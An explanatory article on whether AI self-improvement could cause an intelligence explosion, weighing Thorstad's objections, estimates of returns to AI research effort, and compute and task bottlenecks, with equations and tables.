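Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. He argues that the difficulty lies in the remaining problems themselves, so having machines do the research will not remove it.

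Improvements do get harder to find as the easy ones run out, but better or more numerous researchers can still make faster progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models both effects. In the model, an improvement sustains further improvement only if it adds more research productivity than is lost as the frontier gets harder. Suppose, with invented figures, that a better model makes a laboratory 8% more productive, but the next equal improvement takes 12% more work. Progress then slows by about 4% with each improvement. Thorstad shows that the difficulty grows, but a forecast also has to account for the added productivity.

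Thorstad's third and fourth reasons are bottlenecks and physical limits. If nine-tenths of a process can be made instant and the rest cannot be sped up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Chips face shortages of energy and capital, and transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Either problem could stop an explosion even if greater intelligence made the next idea easier to find.

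Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Leading chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

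This evidence is weaker than it looks, because linear growth in chess ratings means exponential growth in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure that has risen exponentially, and METR's time horizon, which has done so since 2019, is a reasonable candidate. But its exponential growth does not establish the premise either, because systems with longer time horizons would also have to make the next improvement come sooner.

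### How well Chalmers and Bostrom support the premise

Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality is a single comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. The two differed only slightly in their ability to design things, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed "nothing of importance".

Thorstad replies that one case cannot show what happens over a hundred rounds, and that Chalmers took it from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Turing's success may also show that his design ability was far above average rather than slightly above it. Many of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. And Turing's machines could not design anything, so the comparison is weak evidence about designers that build better designers. Given these objections, the Turing example gives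 the thesis almost no support, although the thesis could still be true.

Bostrom offered several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Developers could refine the first computer emulation of a human brain, train a system on a much larger library, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad agrees that these steps could plausibly improve a system but sees no reason to think they would produce superintelligence. Training on enormous amounts of text did make AI far more capable, as Bostrom expected, but the gains came over years without a sudden leap to superintelligence, consistent with Thorstad's doubts.

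Bostrom's assumption that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises came from Moore's law. If computers double in capacity every 18 months while the design effort stays constant, each unit of capacity must be getting easier to add. Thorstad objects that keeping Moore's law going took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

That conclusion depends on how intelligence is measured. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times in those years, a rise of about three millionfold. If capacity is the measure of intelligence, the effort needed to add one unit fell more than 100,000-fold, even though research increased eighteenfold. Bostrom's formula would then still give hyperbolic growth, with a growth exponent of about 1.8 instead of 2.

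If intelligence instead rises by a fixed amount each time capacity doubles, recalcitrance rose eighteenfold, as Thorstad says. His objection that transistors do not measure intelligence therefore matters much more than his objection about research effort. The same forty years of chip-making can support either side until someone establishes how much doubling computing power adds to the ability to do research.

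### Replies to Thorstad

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, answered Thorstad and other critics in *Rebooting the singularity* (2025). They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, which they consider nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. They also defend the strong version, using evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model of when such growth would occur.

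In an interview recorded that October, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad accused people of backpedalling when they retreat to a weak version of the claim. As he describes it, they no longer claim that growth will accelerate or that machines will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He called the weak version "an entirely different claim" that needs its own discussion.

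He is right that the two claims differ, and that defending the weak version does not support Kurzweil's figure of a billion. But his paper does not rule out AI compressing ten years of progress into one, which would not require hyperbolic growth or anything near the gap between humans and mice. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar middle position. It argues that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly produce rapid changes that matter for safety.

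Another problem is whether copies of an AI researcher count as extra researchers. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, one reader objected that running ChatGPT five times does not give research ideas five times as good. Kirk-Giannini asked readers to imagine Ava, a talented engineer whom a laboratory could duplicate. The copies could retrain and work on different problems, whereas a laboratory that keeps hiring has to accept less and less able people. The reader agreed that a few Avas would be nearly as useful as Kirk-Giannini supposed, but expected a company staffed only by Avas to share all her blind spots.

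Both points are plausible, and they apply at different scales. Ten copies may do close to ten times the work of one, while a million copies may do much less than a million times as much.

### The complexity brake

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves gave another reason for diminishing returns in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an article for *MIT Technology Review*. They argued that software with human-level intelligence would require a deep scientific understanding of the mind. As scientists come to understand a natural system better, they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complicated. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake", and expected it to slow progress just where the singularity requires it to accelerate.

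Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that month. He argued that the brain's design cannot be so complicated, because it has to fit into the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes once the repetition is removed. He added that the brain's trillions of connections come from repeating patterns, so scientists do not have to understand each connection separately.

This limits how much there is to discover, but not how long discovering it takes. A safe's code may be only six digits long, but a thief may need a million attempts to find it.

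Developers have since built language models by training large networks on text, without a detailed theory of the mind and without copying the brain, so that much progress did not require deep understanding.

AI research could still slow down if every improvement in training requires more specialised knowledge than the last. Machines have an advantage here, because one model can cover many specialities at once. Thorstad accepts that human research has slowed partly because the growing stock of knowledge is hard to master, and that machines excel at mastering it. He does not think this helps with the other cause, the shortage of easy discoveries.

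### Whether human level is a tipping point

Many versions of the runaway argument assume that self-improvement takes off once machines match people. In a Scroll.in excerpt from his book *2062*, Toby Walsh asks why that level should be special. Human intelligence is a range of different abilities, so there is no single point to pass. Even if people can build a machine more intelligent than themselves, that machine may be unable to improve on itself. Walsh thinks a tipping point below human level is unlikely, because people could already have simulated such a machine and started the process. If the tipping point is far above human level, people may never be clever enough to reach it.

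In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) looked for the threshold of ability at which a learning system could improve itself without limit. He suggested that the average person falls just short of it, but that the scientific community passes because it can abandon a mistaken way of thinking even when individual scientists cannot. He concluded that a takeoff would need a whole community of machine scientists and would therefore be slower than many people imagined. He also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". Programming was instead one of the first skilled jobs that AI did well, which removes one of his reasons for expecting a delay.

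A good reply to Walsh is that people do the research now and their number is limited, but once machines can do the same work, a laboratory can add researchers by buying chips. This reply does not treat human intelligence as special in itself.

If copies of an AI system multiplied a laboratory's research effort by 100, and progress were proportional to effort, the constant k in the growth equation would also rise 100-fold, even if the exponent p stayed the same. In the earlier example with p = 0.5, where each proportional gain takes longer than the one before, A rose 1.8-fold in the first year. With 100 times the effort it would rise about 1,300-fold, which is a century of progress at the old pace. The growth rate would drop from 7,000% a year to under 200% by the end of that year, but an intelligence explosion would already have happened, even though the proportionality thesis is false throughout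 this example.

The weak point is the assumption that 100 times the effort gives 100 times the progress. Copies may duplicate each other's work, and their experiments have to share the same chips.

So Walsh is right that reaching human level doesn't make the next idea easier to find. It matters because it adds to the supply of researchers. That effect may be spread over years, since AI systems match people at some research tasks long before others and contribute to the effort as soon as they can do some of the work. Chalmers likewise allowed that the loop could in principle start with a system well below human level, provided it could improve itself.

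### The mathematical proofs of 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In October OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

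The premise could fail if human intelligence were already close to the maximum. Chalmers thought it unlikely that evolution had happened to stop there, and these results are strong, direct evidence that he was right in the case of mathematics. The best human mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years.

The proofs also weaken the comparison with fishing, because they show that how hard an idea is to find depends partly on who is looking. Thorstad attributes the difficulty to the ideas that remain, but some ideas that had eluded people for generations were within reach of a different kind of researcher.

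The inference from mathematics to AI research is much weaker. A computer can check a proof, so an AI system can try a huge number of approaches and discard the failures with little effort. Go has the same advantage, but only some AI research does. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis also would not obviously help Claude design its successor. In Chalmers's terms, mathematical ability may improve along with AI without being the ability that amplifies itself.

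Another 2026 result is more directly relevant to AI, because training a model consists largely of multiplying matrices. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer, which Andreas Maier (2026) explained in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The previous best method needed about n^2.37, and outside researchers have since independently proved that the faster one works, though it may not be practical for matrices of the size chips handle. AI found an improvement that people had missed, but it also proved that the exponent could go no lower, so even greater intelligence could not reduce it further.

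The proofs also do not measure how fast AI improves AI. AI's mathematical ability rose very quickly in 2026, but AI companies were also adding chips, staff and training data. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* concludes that rapid growth in capability is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that improvement sustains itself. Outside investment can drive rapid growth even when each gain makes the next one slower, and a self-sustaining loop can start too slowly to stand out.

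### Logic and measurement

Part of the premise is true by logic alone. If every machine builds a successor that is better by a fixed proportion, the series has no upper limit. Bostrom's formula is also certain, because it is true by definition.

Whether real AI systems behave like that is an empirical question, and the answer may change as they improve. Answering it requires measuring, on a scale chosen in advance, how much a better system adds to the research that produces its successor and how much harder the next improvement has become. Past data can settle which effect is larger only for the range of ability that AI has already covered.

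Researchers have found efficiency easier to measure than intelligence, because they can count how many copies the same chips can run. Ord points out that models built on this measure describe an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion", with more AI researchers rather than more intelligent ones. He regards these models as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. Researchers can use them to test whether a growing number of AI researchers would outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas, but not to test Chalmers's original claim that a more intelligent researcher is proportionately better at creating intelligence. Nobody has yet measured that directly.

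## Measured returns to AI research effort

Thorstad takes his figure for Moore's law from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, who found that keeping the law going took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. They found the same pattern in agriculture, drug development and the American economy as a whole. Whether this trend would slow down a self-improving machine depends on how quickly its workforce grows.

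### Harder ideas and a fixed workforce

Bloom and his colleagues compared the growth of a technology with the growth of the research behind it. They measured research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. For chips, research effort rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings, while capacity doubled 21 times, so capacity doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort.

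Returns to research effort were much lower in the economy as a whole. American total factor productivity, which measures how much the country produces from given amounts of labour and capital, grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15% a year. Productivity therefore doubled only about once for every four doublings of research effort.

Economists usually describe this with an equation that Jones published in 1995, a more detailed version of the one Kremer took from him:

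dA/dt = δL^λA^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each one. λ accounts for duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ = 0.5. β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ and β are both 1, the number of researchers must double each time A doubles to keep A growing at the same percentage rate.

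With L fixed, the growth exponent p is 1 − β, so any β above zero puts p below 1 and growth slows down. Bloom and his colleagues estimate β at about 3.1 for the American economy, assuming λ = 1. The figures for chips imply a β of only about 0.2, but the effect compounds over 21 doublings. If the workforce had stayed at its 1971 size, chips would have been improving at about an eighteenth of the actual rate by the time they reached 2014 quality.

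According to Cunningham and colleagues, studies of past progress in software and AI algorithms also put this exponent below 1. If so, a fixed number of researchers of fixed ability, whether human or artificial, would not produce an explosion.

### When better software means more researchers

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C, and that A is the efficiency of their software. The number of AI researchers the chips can run is then L = CA. Ord substitutes this into Jones's equation, which gives

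dA/dt = δC^λA^(1 + λ − β)

so that p = 1 + λ − β. The effect of existing technology on the search for new ideas contributes 1 − β to this exponent, as before. The extra λ comes from the workforce, which now grows with its own output. Growth is therefore hyperbolic if λ is greater than β.

Researchers usually report the ratio r = λ/β and call it the returns to research effort. As long as β is positive, r is above 1 exactly when p is above 1. The ratio is easiest to interpret when λ = 1. Integrating Jones's equation then shows that A^β eventually rises in proportion to cumulative research effort. Doubling that effort multiplies A by 2^(1/β), or 2^r, so r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles once.

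The two results from Bloom and his colleagues fall on opposite sides of the threshold. For chips, r is about 5, and p would be about 1.8 if every gain in capacity brought a matching gain in the number of chip researchers. For the American economy, r is about 0.32 and p would be about −1.1. Growth would accelerate only if each 1% gain in productivity brought more than 3% more researchers. An explosion could therefore occur in some technologies and not in others, even though ideas get harder to find.

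Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold with an AI system that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, its efficiency has doubled, so the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months to write them. If the one after that takes eighteen papers, four copies need four and a half months, so progress is slowing.

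But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two copies finish in a month and a half, so progress speeds up even though the work has become harder. Progress speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

In general, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the previous one. The table shows the results for three values of r when λ = 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

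| | r = 0.8 | r = 1.2 | r = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth exponent, p | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.47 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 119% | 89% | 72% |
| Tenth doubling | 29 months | 2.1 months | 9.5 days |
| Time for all ten doublings | 12 years | 3.1 years | 1.7 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. At r = 1 they would take five years.

Progress can be fast for a while even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson give the example of r = 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month because a huge automated workforce has just started work. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows with each doubling, but the software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in under a year.

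### Estimates from the economy, chess and AI

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research behind it. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho of the research group Epoch AI looked for better methods. They added random shocks to Jones's equation and fitted it to the American data from Bloom and his colleagues. They estimated r at about 0.25, slightly lower than the original 0.32.

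Erdil and colleagues also found that the data provide little evidence about cause and effect. Research effort and productivity both rose fairly steadily, with a correlation of 0.974, so for separating λ from β, the 67 years of data are equivalent to about three independent observations. They could not reject a λ of zero, which would mean that measured research effort had no effect on productivity. They conclude that anyone who believes more researchers drove American productivity growth needs other reasons to believe it.

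Computer chess offers better data, because developers have tested and updated the open-source program Stockfish frequently since 2013. Erdil and colleagues converted its Elo ratings into efficiency, the reduction in computing needed to play equally well. They counted a gain of about 99 Elo points as one doubling of efficiency. Jones's equation requires a measure that grows exponentially when research effort does, so this conversion avoids the dispute over whether progress in chess is linear or exponential.

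The central estimate for chess was 0.83. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the reported standard error to calculate a 95% range of 0.53 to 1.12. If AI research resembled work on the chess engine Stockfish, a software intelligence explosion would be unlikely but possible.

Estimates for AI itself are mostly higher. Eth and Davidson collected several from Epoch AI:

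- 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4;
- 1.6 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error;
- 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation;
- 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles known as satisfiability problems.

They also made a rough calculation for algorithms of all kinds. The typical algorithm for large problems became 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, which Eth and Davidson treat with particular caution.

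Eth and Davidson then adjusted the estimates by judgement. Most measurements cover only training efficiency and omit gains from fine-tuning a finished model or from the software that lets it use tools. They thought these gains might up to double r, and that entirely new abilities might double it again. Their best guess for AI software was between about 1 and 4. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a scenario where the stock of chips stops growing, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments. The lower range applies to a software intelligence explosion, and 1 lies well inside it.

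Later that year, Epoch AI published new estimates by Ho and Whitfill (2025) in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each of three fields, and progress by how quickly the computing power needed for a given level of performance had fallen. The table compares their results with the earlier ones.

| Field | Source | Central estimate of r | Range |
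|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | Erdil and colleagues | 0.25 | |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | Ho and Whitfill | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

The ranges for the three fields of AI are 90% intervals. All three central estimates of r are above 1, but only the interval for language models lies entirely above it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) take the results as preliminary evidence that an explosion could happen even as ideas become harder to find. They project that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if r stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress.

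The agreement between these studies is weaker support than it looks. Ho worked on both Epoch AI studies, the later one used the earlier one's statistical method, and Eth and Davidson took most of their figures from Epoch AI. The estimates share many assumptions, so an error in one is likely to appear in the others.

Tadepalli estimates the returns at 1.07 for efficiency alone, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, but argues that AI must also become able to do new research tasks fast enough. He relied mainly on the efficiency of running models rather than training them, and measured research effort by the number of staff at AI laboratories. The estimate is too close to 1 to show the direction of the effect.

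### Weak measures of effort and progress

Chess has a long series of ratings, but Ho and Whitfill had only one average rate of progress for each field of AI. They had to assume that software improved at a constant rate and to start from priors for λ and β, which they chose so that exponential growth was the typical outcome. They suggest that progress may instead have sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

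A single average rate cannot identify λ and β separately. Across the three fields, the estimates of λ average 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. In Jones's equation, λ is normally assumed to be at most 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call estimates this high unrealistic, but hope that the ratio between λ and β is more reliable than either number.

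Even a reliable estimate of the ratio r would not determine how fast progress speeds up. The average estimates, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, make both r and p about 1.39. With the same r but a λ of 1, p would be 1.28.

Counting papers is also a crude measure of research effort. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses "residual connections", an idea that owes much to computer vision. A count of language papers therefore misses some of the work that improved language models, but adding every vision paper would include much irrelevant work. The error matters only if the missing research grew at a different rate from the counted research. Ho and Whitfill think that academic research has grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so a measure based on companies alone would underestimate r.

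Measures of software progress are just as uncertain. One widely used estimate is that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Whitfill that the true figure may be about ten times smaller, because newer algorithms also tended to run on more computing power. A 2,200-fold gain over the same eleven years would lower the growth rate by 23%. For the same research effort, an r of 1.9 would fall to about 1.5.

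Most existing estimates also don't measure the quantity used in the theory. In the theory, better software adds researchers by reducing the compute needed to run a trained model, whereas Ho and Whitfill measured reductions in the compute needed to train one. More efficient training produces a more capable model from the same chips, rather than more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues point out that the equation L = CA then holds only if the research ability of the workforce rises in proportion to training efficiency. Nobody knows whether the returns are similar for training efficiency and running efficiency.

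Ho and Whitfill add that accounting for greater intelligence, and not only for extra copies, could raise or lower r. If a slightly more intelligent researcher is worth far more than an extra copy, the true r could be higher than these estimates. But if A measured intelligence itself, it would probably have grown much more slowly than efficiency did, and r would be lower.

### Progress while computing power was growing

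AI companies gained researchers and chips at the same time, so their record does not show what researchers would have achieved without the extra chips. Ho and Whitfill's alternative calculation, based on OpenAI between 2022 and 2025, illustrates the problem. The company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing about 3.7-fold. They estimate that language models became about three times as efficient to train each year over roughly the same period.

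If staff numbers are the only measure of research effort, these figures give an r of about 1.3. But research also depends on computing power for experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimated its contribution from OpenAI's budget, using economists' assumption that a company in a competitive market spends on each input in proportion to what it adds. In 2024 OpenAI spent $1 billion on computing for research and $700 million on salaries, so computing was 59% of the total. Computing's share rises to about 75% if the staff costs cover only researchers and include their company stock, and Ho and Whitfill settled on an estimate of two-thirds.

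With staff and computing power weighted this way, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, so r is about 0.96. This value applies to a laboratory whose staff and chips both grow. In a software intelligence explosion, only the AI workforce grows. By the same reasoning, a 1% larger workforce would increase research effort by only a third of 1%, so the effective r would be about 0.32.

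Ho and Whitfill apply the same reduction to all their estimates. Even the 1.89 for language models falls to about 0.63, well below the threshold.

The same company's record can give an r of 1.3 or 0.32, depending on how much of the progress is attributed to its chips. The lower figure isn't necessarily right, because OpenAI's budget reflects chip prices and salaries in a few unusual years, and two-thirds is a guess about how research works. But the choice affects r more than most of the uncertainty about how fast software has improved.

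Another difficulty is that the benefit of a new algorithm can depend on the size of the model. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by comparing transformers with LSTMs, an older type of language model. Transformers had a large advantage in training runs that used a great deal of computing power, but a much smaller one in small runs. The researchers also removed individual improvements from a model to see how much each had contributed. The combined gain could be smaller than the product of the separate gains, and the measured rate of progress depended on which older algorithm they used for comparison.

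Measurements of r can be distorted when a new design saves proportionally more computing power on larger models. Suppose, with invented figures, that a design halves the computing power needed to train a small model, but cuts it to a twentieth for a model trained with a thousand times as much. A laboratory adopts the design and then increases its computing power a thousandfold over several years. Its measured efficiency rises from twice to twenty times that of the old design, although nobody has had another idea. If research effort doubled three times over the whole period, the measured r would be about 1.4. Without the larger training runs, it would have been 0.33.

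During a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips would stay fixed, so this source of improvement would disappear. Eth and Davidson raise the related problem that each increase in computing power may have opened up new easy discoveries, because nobody had worked at that scale before. With a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers would have to keep searching at a scale that others had already explored, and their ideas might run out faster than the historical record suggests.

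These effects all make past estimates of r too high as a guide to progress on fixed hardware. Other effects make them too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and AI systems doing research might find ways to learn more from small experiments than people do. Researchers cannot yet say which errors are larger.

### The experiments Ho and Whitfill propose

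Ho and Whitfill argue that further analysis of the historical record will add little, and that researchers should run experiments instead. They would start with training data. Better algorithms and better data have usually arrived together, so published results do not show which caused an improvement. Researchers could train models with old and new versions of each and compare the results. If most of the progress came from better data, Ho and Whitfill might think a software intelligence explosion less likely, although AI systems can also help produce and check data.

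They also suggest randomly assigning researchers computing budgets of different sizes and comparing how much each researcher discovers. AI companies tend to give the most promising projects the most chips, so it is hard to tell whether the chips or the ideas made a project succeed. Random assignment would separate the two and directly estimate how much progress depends on computing power. The two-thirds figure taken from OpenAI's budget can only approximate this.

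Further experiments would test whether algorithms that work well in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could make many of their discoveries with little compute, and a fixed stock of chips would limit them less.

One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that such experiments would add much to existing machine learning research, and suggested studying the specific tasks that AI would have to take over and what still prevents it from doing them. That would help show when AI could do the research without people, but whether progress then sped up would still depend on r.

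Cost is a more practical obstacle. Testing whether an improvement still works at the scale of the most advanced models requires enough computing power to train one, which very few organisations have. Outside researchers could still learn something from AI companies' accounts. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring these companies to report how they divide their research spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI systems that do research.

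## Limits from computing power, unautomated tasks and time

The number of AI researchers could grow faster than ideas get harder to find and still not cause an intelligence explosion, because research also requires chips, human decisions and time spent waiting for results. As the rest of the work speeds up, any part that stays slow limits progress more.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the parts of a program that the processors can share. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes

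1/[(1 − f) + f/s]

times faster. Suppose f is 90%. Speeding up that part tenfold makes the whole 5.3 times faster, and speeding it up a hundredfold makes the whole 9.2 times faster. Even if that part becomes instantaneous, the whole is only ten times faster, because the other 10% takes as long as ever.

With a billion-fold speed-up, a laboratory would do a year of research in about 0.03 seconds, and all the steps that had not sped up would have to fit within that time.

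Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a study of how much human effort AI-assisted work still needs, contrasts it with Gustafson's law of 1988, which describes people using extra processors to tackle a bigger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. A laboratory with almost unlimited thinking could also change the job, for instance by planning its experiments so well that it needed fewer.

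Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to describe how well one input can replace another. In the standard formula, research output F depends on thinking, L, and on everything else, K:

F = [wK^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − w)L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

The number w is the weight of everything else, and at σ = 1 the formula becomes K^w L^(1 − w). The table sets w at 10%, to match the example above. It shows how many times larger research output becomes when the amount of thinking grows and everything else stays fixed.

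| σ | 10 times as much thinking | 1,000 times | A million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 500 | 250,000 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 820 | 810,000 |

At σ = 0, the inputs are useful only in a fixed proportion, like bicycle frames and wheels, so extra thinking adds nothing. Amdahl's law is the case σ = 0.5. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements and research output has a ceiling. At σ = 1 the ceiling disappears, and above 1 the inputs are substitutes, so thinking can do most of the work of the other inputs.

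The values in the three lower rows are fairly close with ten times as much thinking, but differ by a factor of more than 80,000 with a million times as much. A laboratory that has seen only modest gains from AI therefore has little evidence about what huge gains would bring.

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that how far AI can speed up any field, from cancer drugs to software, depends largely on the share of research tasks that AI performs (f), its productivity at those tasks (s) and the strength of the bottlenecks (σ).

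### Whether thinking can replace computing power

Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI, which reduced r to 0.32, assumed that σ between researchers and computing power is 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure it. They put the formula above into Jones's equation for ideas, with K as the computing power available for research. If AI can do everything a human researcher does and the stock of chips is fixed, the condition for an explosion depends on σ:

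- If σ is above 1, r only has to exceed 1, as it would if research needed no chips.
- If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1/(1 − w). If computing has a weight of two-thirds, that means an r above 3.
- If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as technology advances. A fixed number of human researchers could then cause one without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

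Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded to prices. When computing gets cheaper compared with staff, a company buys more of it for each employee. If a 1% fall in the relative price raises computing per employee by more than 1%, the two are substitutes. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

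They tried two specifications and got opposite results. When they treated raw computing power as the input to research, they estimated σ at 2.58, which means researchers could replace chips fairly easily. When they instead used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

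An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose that computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and a company buys 380 times as much of it per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58. If the company's largest model also takes 1,000 times as much computing to train, a full-scale experiment costs 100 times as much relative to wages, yet the number of such experiments per employee falls by only 62%. Measured by the number of these experiments, σ is about 0.2. The company has paid far more to keep running them, which suggests that its researchers cannot do without them.

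The answer therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. During a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips would be fixed, so the largest training runs would stop using more of them. Whether experiments have to grow would still matter, because it determines what we can infer from past spending about how well researchers can work around a shortage of chips.

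Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at a much larger scale, but they can already make some predictions from very small training runs, and further research might improve them. More efficient algorithms do not solve the problem by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for frontier training by the same factor. If researchers could learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, they could run 1,000 times as many useful experiments on the same chips. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind does not change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small runs.

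The data are too weak to choose between the two specifications. Based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research used a third as much computing power as training for every company and year. This assumption fixes the number of full-scale experiments a company could run, so they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong". Their staff numbers also include people who do no research, and they had to estimate many salaries from job advertisements and similar sources.

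Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. This would be a cheaper alternative to randomised experiments like those Ho and Whitfill propose.

If σ is below 1, limited computing power puts a ceiling on research output, but that ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1. If computing has a weight of two-thirds, an unlimited supply of researchers would raise output by only 50% at σ = 0.5, but fivefold at σ = 0.8 and about 38-fold at σ = 0.9. An elasticity of 0.9 would therefore rule out endless acceleration but could still allow a very sharp rise for a while.

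The supply of chips could also limit how much better algorithms help. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which a better algorithm helps only if the laboratory has enough training compute to use it. In that case, once the stock of chips stops growing, capability reaches a fixed level, however good the algorithms become. They add that researchers may have found mostly algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If the stock of chips were fixed, researchers would have more reason to look for other kinds.

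### Research tasks that AI cannot do

Extra chips do not help with a task that AI cannot do at all. Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, treats AI research as a large set of tasks that are complements, with σ at 0.61 in the main calculation. AI can become more efficient, getting more done with the same chips on the tasks it already performs, or more capable, which Tadepalli defines as being able to do a larger share of the tasks.

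If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and people concentrate on the remaining 10%, an unlimited supply of AI labour multiplies research output by at most about 370. If research needed every task in a fixed proportion, the limit would be a factor of ten. In either case, progress eventually slows unless the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking.

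If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks. Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 people and its chips can do the work of another 1,000. Its research output cannot exceed that of 2,000 people, even if AI learns to do almost everything. Greater efficiency, by contrast, adds to the population of AI researchers.

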